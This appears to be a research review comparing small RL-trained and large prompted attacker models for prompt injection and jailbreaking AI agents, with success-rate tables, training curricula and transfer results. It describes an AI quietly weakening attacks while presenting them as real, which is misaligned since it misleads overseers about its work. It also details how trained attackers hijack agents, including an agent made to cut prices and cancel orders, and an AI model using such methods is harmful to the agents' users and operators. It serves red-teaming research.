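RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in 2025, instead trains the attacker against the defended target and an undefended one at the same time, so that some groups always contain successes. When Yin and colleagues re-ran it for the PISmith paper, it used twice as many training queries as PISmith and reached 48% on Meta-SecAlign-8B. Researchers testing a rival's method have less reason to tune it well, so the true gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith may be smaller. RL-Hammer came close to PISmith on InjecAgent, a simpler test in which the agent makes a single decision. Against GPT-5-nano, it reached 86%, compared with 95% for PISmith and 11% for plain GRPO. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's *Learning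 to Inject* (2026) describes another RL attacker, which was competitive with RL-Hammer on a much smaller query budget. It succeeded 21.88% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, where fixed attack templates failed completely.

Partial credit is another way to learn from failed attacks. The update rule in Red-TTT uses a graded score for how far the target went towards complying. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) had a judge score each attack's coherence, whether or not the attack worked, and found that success fell from 67.0% to 58.5% without this score. However, a partial-credit score may reward the wrong thing, which can lead to reward hacking. *Learning to Inject* gives an example: a target can become more inclined to comply without becoming more likely to make the tool call the attacker needs.

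PISmith and RL-Hammer both depend on the attacker sometimes succeeding against the real target, or on what it learns from an easy target transferring to the real one. Neither happened with GPT-5.6 Terra or the less robust GPT-5.6 Luna, and both methods scored 0% against them even with ten attempts.

### A sequence of harder targets

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues kept PISmith as the training method and the same small attacker, Qwen3-4B, but trained it against a series of increasingly hard targets. The first was a model the attacker could already beat some of the time, and the last was the model they wanted to test. The tasks stayed the same throughout.

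The test cases came from AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt-injection cases in which an agent handles GitHub repositories, shopping or everyday errands. The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases. The table shows success rates on the full set with one attempt and with ten.

| Training sequence | Against Luna (1 / 10 attempts) | Against Terra (1 / 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the final target | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
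| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

Training an attacker against a weak target before a strong one does not guarantee that what it learns will transfer. The attacker learned to beat GPT-4o-mini easily, but with blunt attacks that openly contradicted the user's request, which developers train robust models to reject. When it moved on to Luna, it did little better than it had before training. GPT-5-nano was a better first target because the strategies that beat it still worked on Luna.

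The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Of the two-stage sequences that end in Luna, one produced an attacker more than 60 times as successful as the other with ten attempts. The final stage of training, against Terra, also improved the attacker's result against Luna, the easier target, from 87.5% to 93.8%.

Yin and colleagues suggest a quick way to choose the next target, which is to run the frozen attacker against the candidates and pick the most robust one on which it succeeds at all. They tested Terra this way, with ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The one also trained on Luna succeeded in about 34 attempts (1.9%), spread over 11 cases (6.1%). Starting from that attacker, the same training procedure reached 45.0% on the full set.

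Zero successes in 1,800 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%. At that rate, roughly one in 40 groups of 15 attempts would contain a success to learn from, so an attacker trained directly against Terra might eventually have started to improve in a much longer run, at considerable cost. The researchers report only one result for each sequence, so it's hard to know how reliably an attacker improves in a stage that starts from 11 cases.

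The experiments show that a very small model can learn to hijack agents running on far more capable models, but neither the main results nor the appendices include a prompted frontier model as an attacker for comparison. Apart from the other RL methods, the baselines are the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and a stock attack that comes with the test set, and both score zero or very close to it against frontier targets.

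Someone has to choose the sequence of targets, and a suitable intermediate target has to exist. OpenAI avoided this choice with GPT-Red by training the targets alongside the attacker, so that they became harder to attack as the attacker improved.

### Transfer to other targets

Building a new sequence for every model would take a lot of resources. Yin and colleagues therefore took the attacker whose training had ended with Terra and tested it, without more training, on six models it had not been trained against.

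| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against prompt injection | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The untrained attacker scored zero on five of these and 0.2% on Muse Spark, so most of what the attacker learned cannot have been specific to Terra. With ten attempts, the trained attacker did slightly better against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, than against Terra.

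The attacker's skill carried over less evenly between subjects. With ten attempts against GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded on 80.0% of the GitHub cases, which resemble its training, but only 15.0% of the shopping cases. Against Terra on AgentDojo, a separate set of 629 cases, it succeeded on 29.9% overall. Its success rate there was 91.4% on cases set in the messaging service Slack and 17.7% on those involving email, calendars and files. Giving the target more time to reason made little difference. On AgentDyn, the attacker's success rate with ten attempts fell from 48.4% at Terra's low reasoning setting to 43.6% at the high one.

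The trained attacker may be most valuable as a starting point for further training, since it is already past the cold start. One more round of training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised its ten-attempt success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported better resistance to prompt injection, but the extra training still raised the attacker's success rate on the new model from 22.0% to 73.9%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family, the attacker reached only 7.3%. Its single-attempt rate on Sol's GitHub cases was 7.9%, though, well above the 1.9% at which the Terra stage began, so another stage would probably work, but the researchers couldn't afford to run it.

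Slingshot, the attacker in Nellessen and Kachman's experiments, transferred much less reliably. It has 7 billion parameters and no tools. It tries to persuade an agent that has tools to use them in a way the agent would normally refuse, and the test environment checks whether the forbidden tool call took place. Slingshot trained against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, alternating between two versions, one of which was instructed to watch for security problems. On 41 unseen tasks, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the same model when it was instructed to attack before this training.

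That gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers picked the 41 tasks for the untrained model's low success rate of at most 6%, which nearly guaranteed a tiny baseline. The gap also doesn't show how larger attackers would perform. The 67.0% is still impressive for tasks the attacker had not seen.

Results on other targets varied widely. Slingshot reached 57.8% against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the untrained model scored 40.7% against Gemini when it had no attack instructions and just pursued the task, so training added only about 15 points there. Against GPT-5 Nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot scored 1.0% or less, slightly worse than the untrained model. It had converged on short, command-like messages, which evidently only some developers' safety training handles well. An attacker trained against several different targets is less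 likely to settle on a style that works on only one family of models, which may be part of why the sequence in *Climbing the Hill* transferred better.

Training against a weak target can still produce an effective attacker. Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker called DialTree against a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the attacker on 397 example conversations, partly to make it refuse less often. During RL, it tried several messages at each turn of a conversation, so attacks that shared the same history could be compared. DialTree then jailbroke 12 other models in conversations of up to five turns, with an average success rate of 81.5%. The rate ranged from 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B to 90% on GPT-4.1-mini, and was 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best of eight earlier jailbreak methods averaged about 37%.

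It's unclear why training against a 1-billion-parameter target was enough here, when training against GPT-4o-mini first didn't help the injection attacker against Luna. DialTree's targets were models from 2025 or earlier, and it could react to their replies during the conversation, while the injection attacker had to write its text in advance. Jailbreaks may also have more in common across models than injections do. Any of these differences could matter, but no experiment has isolated their effects.

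### Transfer to other tasks and goals

An attacker can also fail to transfer because its training covered too few kinds of task. PISmith's 87% came from an attacker trained on 100 examples of one kind of question answering. With 300 examples of three kinds, it reached 99%. The gain was larger against agents. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, an attacker trained only on office tasks succeeded on 38% of cases within ten attempts, and adding GitHub tasks from AgentDyn raised this to 75%. Both gains may come partly from having more examples, but they fit the uneven results between subjects in *Climbing the Hill*.

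Attacks with new goals are even harder. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted one attacker that could pursue any goal a tester described in plain language. They had a 235-billion-parameter model write specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request and a scoring rubric for the judge, then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting instructions. The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on goals from its training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals.

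Training added 51 points on familiar goals and 8.5 on new ones. But a language model judged the familiar goals, while fixed programs checked for specific signs of success on the new ones. Some new goals scored zero both before and after training because their automatically written instructions no longer matched what the program checked for. These zeros lower the new goals' average both before and after training, and probably make the gain look smaller than it was.

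Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals, but it had ranked lower in the researchers' selection test, which used only familiar goals. Longer training involved a similar trade-off: three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. A tester who wants an attacker for goals that nobody has thought of yet should probably stop training sooner, and test it on a few goals kept out of the training data to find out when.

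## What size and general ability still contribute

A small trained attacker loses much of its advantage when the goals or tools are new to it, and a model with broader knowledge would probably do better there. General ability makes a large difference to how well a model attacks. But most of the evidence comes from models that were prompted rather than trained to attack, so it doesn't show whether a large model would still outperform a small one trained for the task.

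### Better models are better prompted attackers

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports the biggest comparison, with more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The 22 attackers were open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to jailbreak its target on 50 harmful requests, using published attack methods with about 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the best method's result for each pairing.

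One study measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success over all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84.

The researchers fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing before the test, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. Some of the models then answered the harmful requests themselves instead of writing attacks, and needed more training on ordinary instructions. No model's exam score changed by more than about four percentage points. The smallest models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, often produced incoherent or repetitive text after the fine-tuning and took several tries to get right, so the procedure may partly explain their poor results. This problem doesn't affect the trend among the larger attackers.

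The target's ability also mattered. Attack success declined gradually as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and fell quickly above that. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their low scores would predict.

General ability also helped attackers choose among their own attempts. When Panfilov and colleagues varied the model that graded attempts during an attack, the share of requests for which at least one of 25 attempts worked barely changed. However, the top-ranked attempt succeeded more often when the grader was more capable. A tester therefore needs a capable grader only when they must rely on one attempt and can't check them all afterwards.

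An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its exam scores in the social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology and philosophy, and less with its scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. That may be right, but the weaker link to science may also be partly an artefact, because the science scores look less reliable and noise in a score weakens its correlations. After the fine-tuning, one 32-billion-parameter model's chemistry score rose by 18 points and its engineering score by 13, though nobody had set out to teach it either subject. Its scores in economics, health, philosophy and psychology moved by three points at most.

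### Reading the fitted curve

To predict success from the two exam scores, Panfilov and colleagues first converted each score p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The capability gap is the difference

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the median fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 δ − 0.79

When attacker and target have the same score, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate reaches 50% when the attacker is somewhat more capable than the target, at a δ of about 0.46. The table shows the curve's predictions for a target that scores 80%.

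| Attacker's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 65% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter attacker scored 46% on the exam and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 62%. Based on the curve, this tenfold increase in size would raise the predicted success rate against the same target from roughly 3% to 9%.

Size is a poor guide to ability across model generations, though. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 37%, while the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 32%. The finding that stronger models attack better is about ability rather than size.

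A simple curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely predicted attack success against the closed reasoning models, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study. This doesn't show that ability itself protects a target, because more capable targets are usually newer and their developers have had longer to train them against jailbreaks. The four Llama exceptions suggest that safety training can protect a weak model from much stronger attackers.

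The researchers also used the curve to forecast how human testers will do, treating a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. Against a future target that scores 95%, the formula predicts a human success rate of about 11%. But a fixed score doesn't account for training or, as the researchers acknowledge, for what people learn from one attack to the next.

### Why trained attackers can beat the curve

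Panfilov and colleagues varied general ability among attackers that had no training in attacking. The studies of small attackers instead take one small model and vary its training. Both approaches can find large effects because how well a model attacks depends on both its general ability and what it has learned about attacking. Exam scores can be used to estimate attacking skill only when the attackers have had similar practice at attacking.

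A trained attacker can do far better than the curve predicts. DialTree, the 8-billion-parameter attacker that Guo and colleagues trained, jailbroke Claude Sonnet 4 in 71% of cases. Assuming Claude Sonnet 4 would score 80% on the exam, the curve predicts that success rate only for an attacker that scores about 91%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models in Panfilov and colleagues' study scored about 40%, and for that score the curve predicts a 2% success rate. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the exact numbers mean little, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

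Panfilov and colleagues concede that their framework may miss a weak model that somebody has trained into a strong attacker, but reply that such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. The evidence since then is mixed. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6 Terra had some success against all six other models they tried. *AutoPI* describes an outside test of the same attacker on AgentDojo. Against an easier target, it succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the stock attack text. Against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, the most robust target in the test, it broke only 5 of 97 scenarios, compared with 4 for the stock text and 6 for AutoPI's own untrained method. These differences are far too small to rank the three, but they suggest that the attacker's training helped very little against that target.

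### When the job is more than writing an attack

Most small attackers only have to write the text of an attack, because someone else has already chosen its goal and where it goes. General ability should matter more when the attacker also has to explore an unfamiliar system and write code.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on a job of this kind. In each of 70 security challenges, the model had to break an AI system and recover a "flag", a hidden code that proved it had succeeded. It started with a short description and a programming notebook, the same material that human contestants get. It had up to 100 steps per run and, with one exception, ten runs at each challenge.

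| Model | Challenges solved (of 70) | Share of all runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.0% |

The leading closed models did far better than most of the open ones, though the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o, which solved 24 challenges. The 70-billion-parameter Llama solved none, not even the easy challenges that Llama 4 Scout and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen solved. It probably struggled to operate the tools, in which case its score is weak evidence about its knowledge of attacks.

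Even the weaker of the leading models often succeeded on the challenges that most resemble the small attackers' job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 62% of runs on ordinary prompt injection, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. On "system exploitation", Claude succeeded in 26% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 12% and DeepSeek-R1 in none. On the challenges rated hard, Claude succeeded in 14% and no other model exceeded 3%.

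All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and none was trained specifically to attack, so the scores show only how much general ability helped at that time. A model like Qwen QwQ-32B might improve a great deal with a few thousand worked examples, since training on about that many brought AgentBreaker's 30-billion-parameter model almost to the level of Claude Opus 4.5. AgentBreaker also had to explore its targets, but its harness divided the work into stages.

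### Stronger attackers on current models

The best recent evidence for general ability comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, 16 copies of an attacking model ran at once, in eight teams of two. The copies tried injections on the target, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. They had little reason to refuse, because the attacker's goal in each of 100 scenarios was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading for somebody who had asked to book a chemistry tutor.

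The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
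| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The three Flash models were about equally good at attacking, but Gemini 4 Argon was much better. With the full budget of 320 queries, it even succeeded in attacking itself in 34% of scenarios. The paper reports one of the pairings twice, with success rates of 89% and 83%, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. The differences between Argon and the Flash models in the middle rows are about 40 points.

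Argon's agents gathered around promising approaches sooner. They were also better at disguising the unwanted action as part of the user's task and wording it to avoid suspicion. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Argon scored 87.4%, while the four attackers compared with it scored between 22.3% and 54.4%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that skill at injection correlates with skill in other kinds of hacking. The correlation is at most suggestive, because it rests on only five attackers, one of which was far ahead on everything.

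The capability gap explains the results in this table poorly. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22.3%, yet Flash broke GLM in 93% of scenarios. A target's training against injection evidently matters more than its capability.

In attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers also tested how much an attacker benefits from knowing what has worked before. Each team normally received a strategy from a list compiled during attacks on an older Gemini model. In other runs the list started empty, and the software either left it empty or added strategies as attacks succeeded.

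| Attacker | No list | List from an older target | List built during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The old list tripled the success rate of the weaker attacker, Flash, but barely helped Argon, which could presumably work out those strategies itself. Lessons from the current target raised both attackers' success rates by 30 percentage points. Even a very capable attacker therefore needs knowledge it can get only by attacking that target, which is the best argument for training. But Argon acquired this knowledge through written notes, with no change to its weights, and even without a list it did far better than Flash did with one built during the test.

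### Training a frontier model to attack

GPT-Red is the clearest test of what training adds to a model that is already large. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, a form of RL in which the attacker and its targets train against each other.

In each round, the software picks a task, such as researching a topic on the web, and one of many defending models to carry it out. It also picks a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, and one place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them based on the results. It earns a reward only if the final version works and follows the rules. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The procedure then updates both models.

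In a smaller experiment with a single attacker and defender, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better against nearly all versions of the defender. When OpenAI trained an attacker without updating the defenders, it did better against the models it had practised on and worse against others.

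OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as it uses for the RL stage of a production model. The defenders included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, and the tasks covered browsing, email, coding and reading images. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training so that GPT-Red kept its general skills.

The main baseline, a prompted GPT-5.5, is the same model that GPT-Red started from, so size is fixed and the difference in results comes from the training. (Some of it may come from refusals, if the prompted GPT-5.5 had kept its training to decline harmful requests.)

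The first test used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans therefore comes from the harness that lets it query the target. The rest comes from training, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries and tended to make more of them. The researchers note that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

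In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The test used ten scenarios, none of them from GPT-Red's training. Each attacker could choose which scenario to work on next and apply lessons from one to another. Over three runs each, the two models progressed about equally well through the easy scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the hard ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

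General ability was enough for the easy scenarios, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that training a frontier model to attack was a waste of money. The result also fits the finding that training helps a small model most against strong defences. But there were only ten scenarios, all involving one agent and one type of harm.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price too, and cancel another customer's order. This is only one case, but a small attacker that writes its text in a single pass would have had trouble carrying out this attack.

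### Why 4% and 45% don't compare

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, after which GPT-Red's success rate against the new model in the competition scenarios was below 4%. Two months later, Yin and colleagues reported that their 4-billion-parameter attacker had a 45.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra. The two tests had little in common, so these results don't show that the small model outperformed GPT-Red, the product of an enormous training run, by a factor of ten.

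| | GPT-Red | Small attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Below 4% | 45.0% |
| What it counts | Average over attempts | Cases with at least one success in ten attempts |
| Target | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Target's reasoning effort | Roughly high | Medium |
| Scenarios | OpenAI's copy of a public competition | AgentDyn |
| Had the target trained on this attacker's attacks? | Yes | No |

Yin and colleagues report figures that can remove some of these differences. Counting single attempts lowers the small attacker's result from 45.0% to 18.3%, and setting Terra to high reasoning effort lowers it again to 17.6%. The version of the target matters more. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model when it announced GPT-Red, and the small attacker, which had not trained against Sol, succeeded in only 2.9% of single attempts against it.

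The two figures are then about the same, but this doesn't mean that the attackers are equally good. The scenarios still differ, and an average over GPT-Red's attempts, which can build on earlier ones, isn't the same as an average over independent attempts. Most importantly, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red in particular, so a low success rate for GPT-Red shows that the defence improved. The small attacker's success against Terra shows that some weaknesses remained after that training, though GPT-Red might well have found them too if OpenAI had run it on AgentDyn. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

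### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of size from that of training, researchers would need to run at least four attackers on the same targets and cases: a small model and a large one, each in a prompted and a trained version. None of the studies discussed so far did this. The table shows which of the four each study tested and their success rates, which are comparable only within a row.

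| Study | Small, prompted | Small, trained | Large, prompted | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 25.4% | 51.2% | 45.2% | – |
| AgentBreaker | 52.4% | 66.1% | 60.4% to 68.2% | – |
| Yin and colleagues, against GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 47.3% | – | – |
| Wallace and colleagues | – | – | Below 84% | 84% |

The studies that trained small attackers did not train a large one in the same way, so there are two possible explanations when a small trained attacker matches a large prompted one. Attacking may be a skill that a small model can master, in which case a large model would gain nothing from training. Or training may help every model, and the large one would pull ahead again if it were trained too.

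The DeepMind test of strategy lists comes closest to showing whether practice against a target helps a weaker attacker catch up with a stronger one. It compared a weaker and a stronger attacker, each with and without lessons from the current target. The gap between them was 56 percentage points in both cases, so practice didn't help the weaker model catch up. But these attackers learned by reading notes, which may suit stronger models better than RL does. The stronger attacker also had more successes to learn from.

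RL could favour large models for a similar reason. In 150 queries per scenario, the Flash attackers found almost no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, so an attacker trained from one of them would have almost nothing to learn from. As an attacker, Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios, so it could start training at once. Yin and colleagues had to train a 4-billion-parameter model on two intermediate targets before it could learn from attacking Terra. A larger model might have needed only one, or none.

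My guess is that the gap between small and large attackers is narrow on targets and tools like those in training, where a small model can learn what works, and wider elsewhere. The small attacker that Zhou and colleagues trained fell behind DeepSeek-R1 on unfamiliar tools, though DeepSeek-R1 had no attack training.

The experiment would also need to define "the same budget". It could mean the same number of queries to the target, which favors the large model because it uses more computation on each attack. It could also mean the same computing power, in which case a 4-billion-parameter model can write roughly 50 times as much text as a 200-billion-parameter one and so make many more attempts. Researchers should report results under both definitions, test several sizes from one model family, and include targets and tools that none of the attackers had seen in training.

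## Frontier models that refuse to attack

In many comparisons, the frontier model refuses some cases, and each refusal counts as a failed attack. This lowers its score for a reason unrelated to its size or its practice at attacking. A refusal-trained attacker is one built on a model whose developer trained it to decline harmful requests.

Developers train most small open-weight models to refuse too. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train those refusals away, while customers of a closed frontier model usually can't. Small attackers may therefore outperform frontier models partly because their users were able to retrain them.

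### Three causes of a low score

A refusal-trained attacker can fail in three ways. It can openly refuse to write the attack, so nothing reaches the target. It can quietly underperform by presenting a harmless or weakened attack as a real one, as when one of Lanyado and Cohen's attackers wrote a payload that only printed a greeting. This needn't involve a plan to deceive, since training that favours safe text could have the same effect. Finally, it can try its best but lack the skill to write an attack that works.

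Open refusals are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to tell when a model quietly weakens its attack, because a weakened attack looks like a clumsy one in the logs. Weakening an attack can even raise the model's score if the judge is lenient enough to accept the harmless version.

One way to detect quiet underperformance is to compare an attacker's success on harmful and harmless goals. Suppose a frontier model succeeds on 70% of cases with harmless goals and, excluding open refusals, on 40% with harmful goals. Some of that drop occurs because targets resist harmful goals more. If a second attacker that never refuses drops only from 60% to 50% on the same cases, the target's resistance probably explains about 10 points of the frontier model's 30-point drop, and quiet underperformance may explain the other 20.

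An attacker model can quietly fail even when it has been trained not to refuse. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter attacker, trained to avoid refusals, that lost track of its goal in conversations of more than about 15 turns. By turn 20 or 30, it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. This was probably because its training examples were all single messages, so it was never trained to keep attacking through a long, polite conversation.

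### How refusals change a ranking

Suppose a frontier model refuses to attack in 30 of 100 cases and succeeds in 80% of the other 70, for an overall score of 56%. A small model that never refuses and succeeds in 60% of cases ranks higher, even though the frontier model succeeds much more often when it attacks.

In general, a model that refuses a share r of cases and succeeds on a share q of the rest scores (1 − r) × q. If the small model scores s, its lead is

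s − (1 − r)q = (s − q) + rq

The first term is the difference in skill, and the second is the effect of refusals. Here the small model is 20 points behind on skill but gains 24 from the frontier model's refusals, so it leads by 4. The two models would tie if the frontier model refused 25% of the cases.

This split assumes that the refused cases were as easy as the others. Without refusals, the frontier model would still score 56% if it failed all 30 of those cases, and 86% if it succeeded on all of them. The small model could therefore be anywhere from 4 points ahead to 26 points behind.

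If the frontier model refuses at random and all cases are equally hard, the refusals hardly matter once each attacker gets three attempts, because the two reach about 91% and 94%. But if the frontier model refuses the same 30 cases every time, its score can't exceed 70%, however many attempts the tester allows.

Refusal rates can be high enough to make a score meaningless. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so it could have scored at most about 15%, even if every attack it wrote had worked. GPT-4 is an old model, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones.

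Refusals by the attacker also make targets look safer than they are. The trained attacker in *ADVERSA* still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Owiredu-Ashley warns that this inflates Gemini's apparent resistance. The effect was probably small, since the refusals took up only three of about 41 turns across Gemini's five conversations.

Researchers can also mistake technical errors for refusals. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of the time. Erdem then checked the full logs and found that the supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

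The errors cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Claude completed the whole attack in the other 61. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed it in 85 of 100. Claude therefore ranks well below Gemini if the interrupted runs count as failures, but above it if they are excluded. None of the four models kept refusing in any of the 400 runs, all of which described the job as an authorised security test. Refusal rates evidently depend a good deal on the task and its description, so a rate from one study shouldn't be applied to another.

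### Refusals in working tools

While Lanyado and Cohen were building AgentBreaker, some frontier models refused to act as the attacker, which crashed the scan. They didn't want to jailbreak their own software, so they skipped the tools involved. They also argued that frontier models refuse more with each better-aligned release, and gave this as a reason to train a small model.

It's unclear whether skipped tools count as failures in the final scores. If they do, a few refusals would be enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.2 finished 3.0 points behind AgentBreaker, but by the formula above, if it refused to attack 4.5% of the vulnerable tools, it did as well as AgentBreaker on the rest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished 5.7 points behind, the figure is 8.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, so refusals didn't keep every frontier model from outscoring AgentBreaker in this test.

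The refusals in AgentBreaker's first training set could also have lowered its own score. If 5% of the examples were refusals, a student model that copied the examples perfectly would refuse 5% of the time. Keeping only successful attacks should remove most refusals, but some may have got in because an attack with many steps can include a refusal partway through and still succeed.

Filtering out the refusals was one of the three changes behind the second version's 6.5-point gain. Refusals alone could explain that gain only if the first version lost about 10% of the vulnerable tools to them, which is possible but was not measured.

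A refusal can do more damage when the model runs the whole test. The security firm Dreadnode built an agent that takes an operator's goals in plain language, chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the findings. It once ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on the agent, said it sometimes refused to build legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's objective as harmful.

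Highly aligned frontier models declined to generate tests for sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Such a refusal can remove a whole category of tests rather than a single attack, and readers of the results could mistake the missing category for one in which the target had no failures. Because of these refusals, Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge in the Llama Scout test. Kimi is a large model, so avoiding refusals doesn't necessarily require a small attacker.

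### Willingness without skill

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested whether refusals are the main thing holding attackers back. If they are, removing them should make a model attack much better. The paper compared an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with one version that no longer refused and another trained with RL to attack. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1.

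| Attacker | One message | Conversation of up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Removing the refusals didn't help. The five-point drop in the conversation score is only about one standard error on a test of 200 requests, so the first two attackers may be equally good. Attack training raised the ordinary model's conversation score by 31 points, so almost all of this model's weakness came from a lack of skill. The gain didn't come purely from learning to attack GPT-4.1, because the trained attacker also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of the requests against three models it had not trained against.

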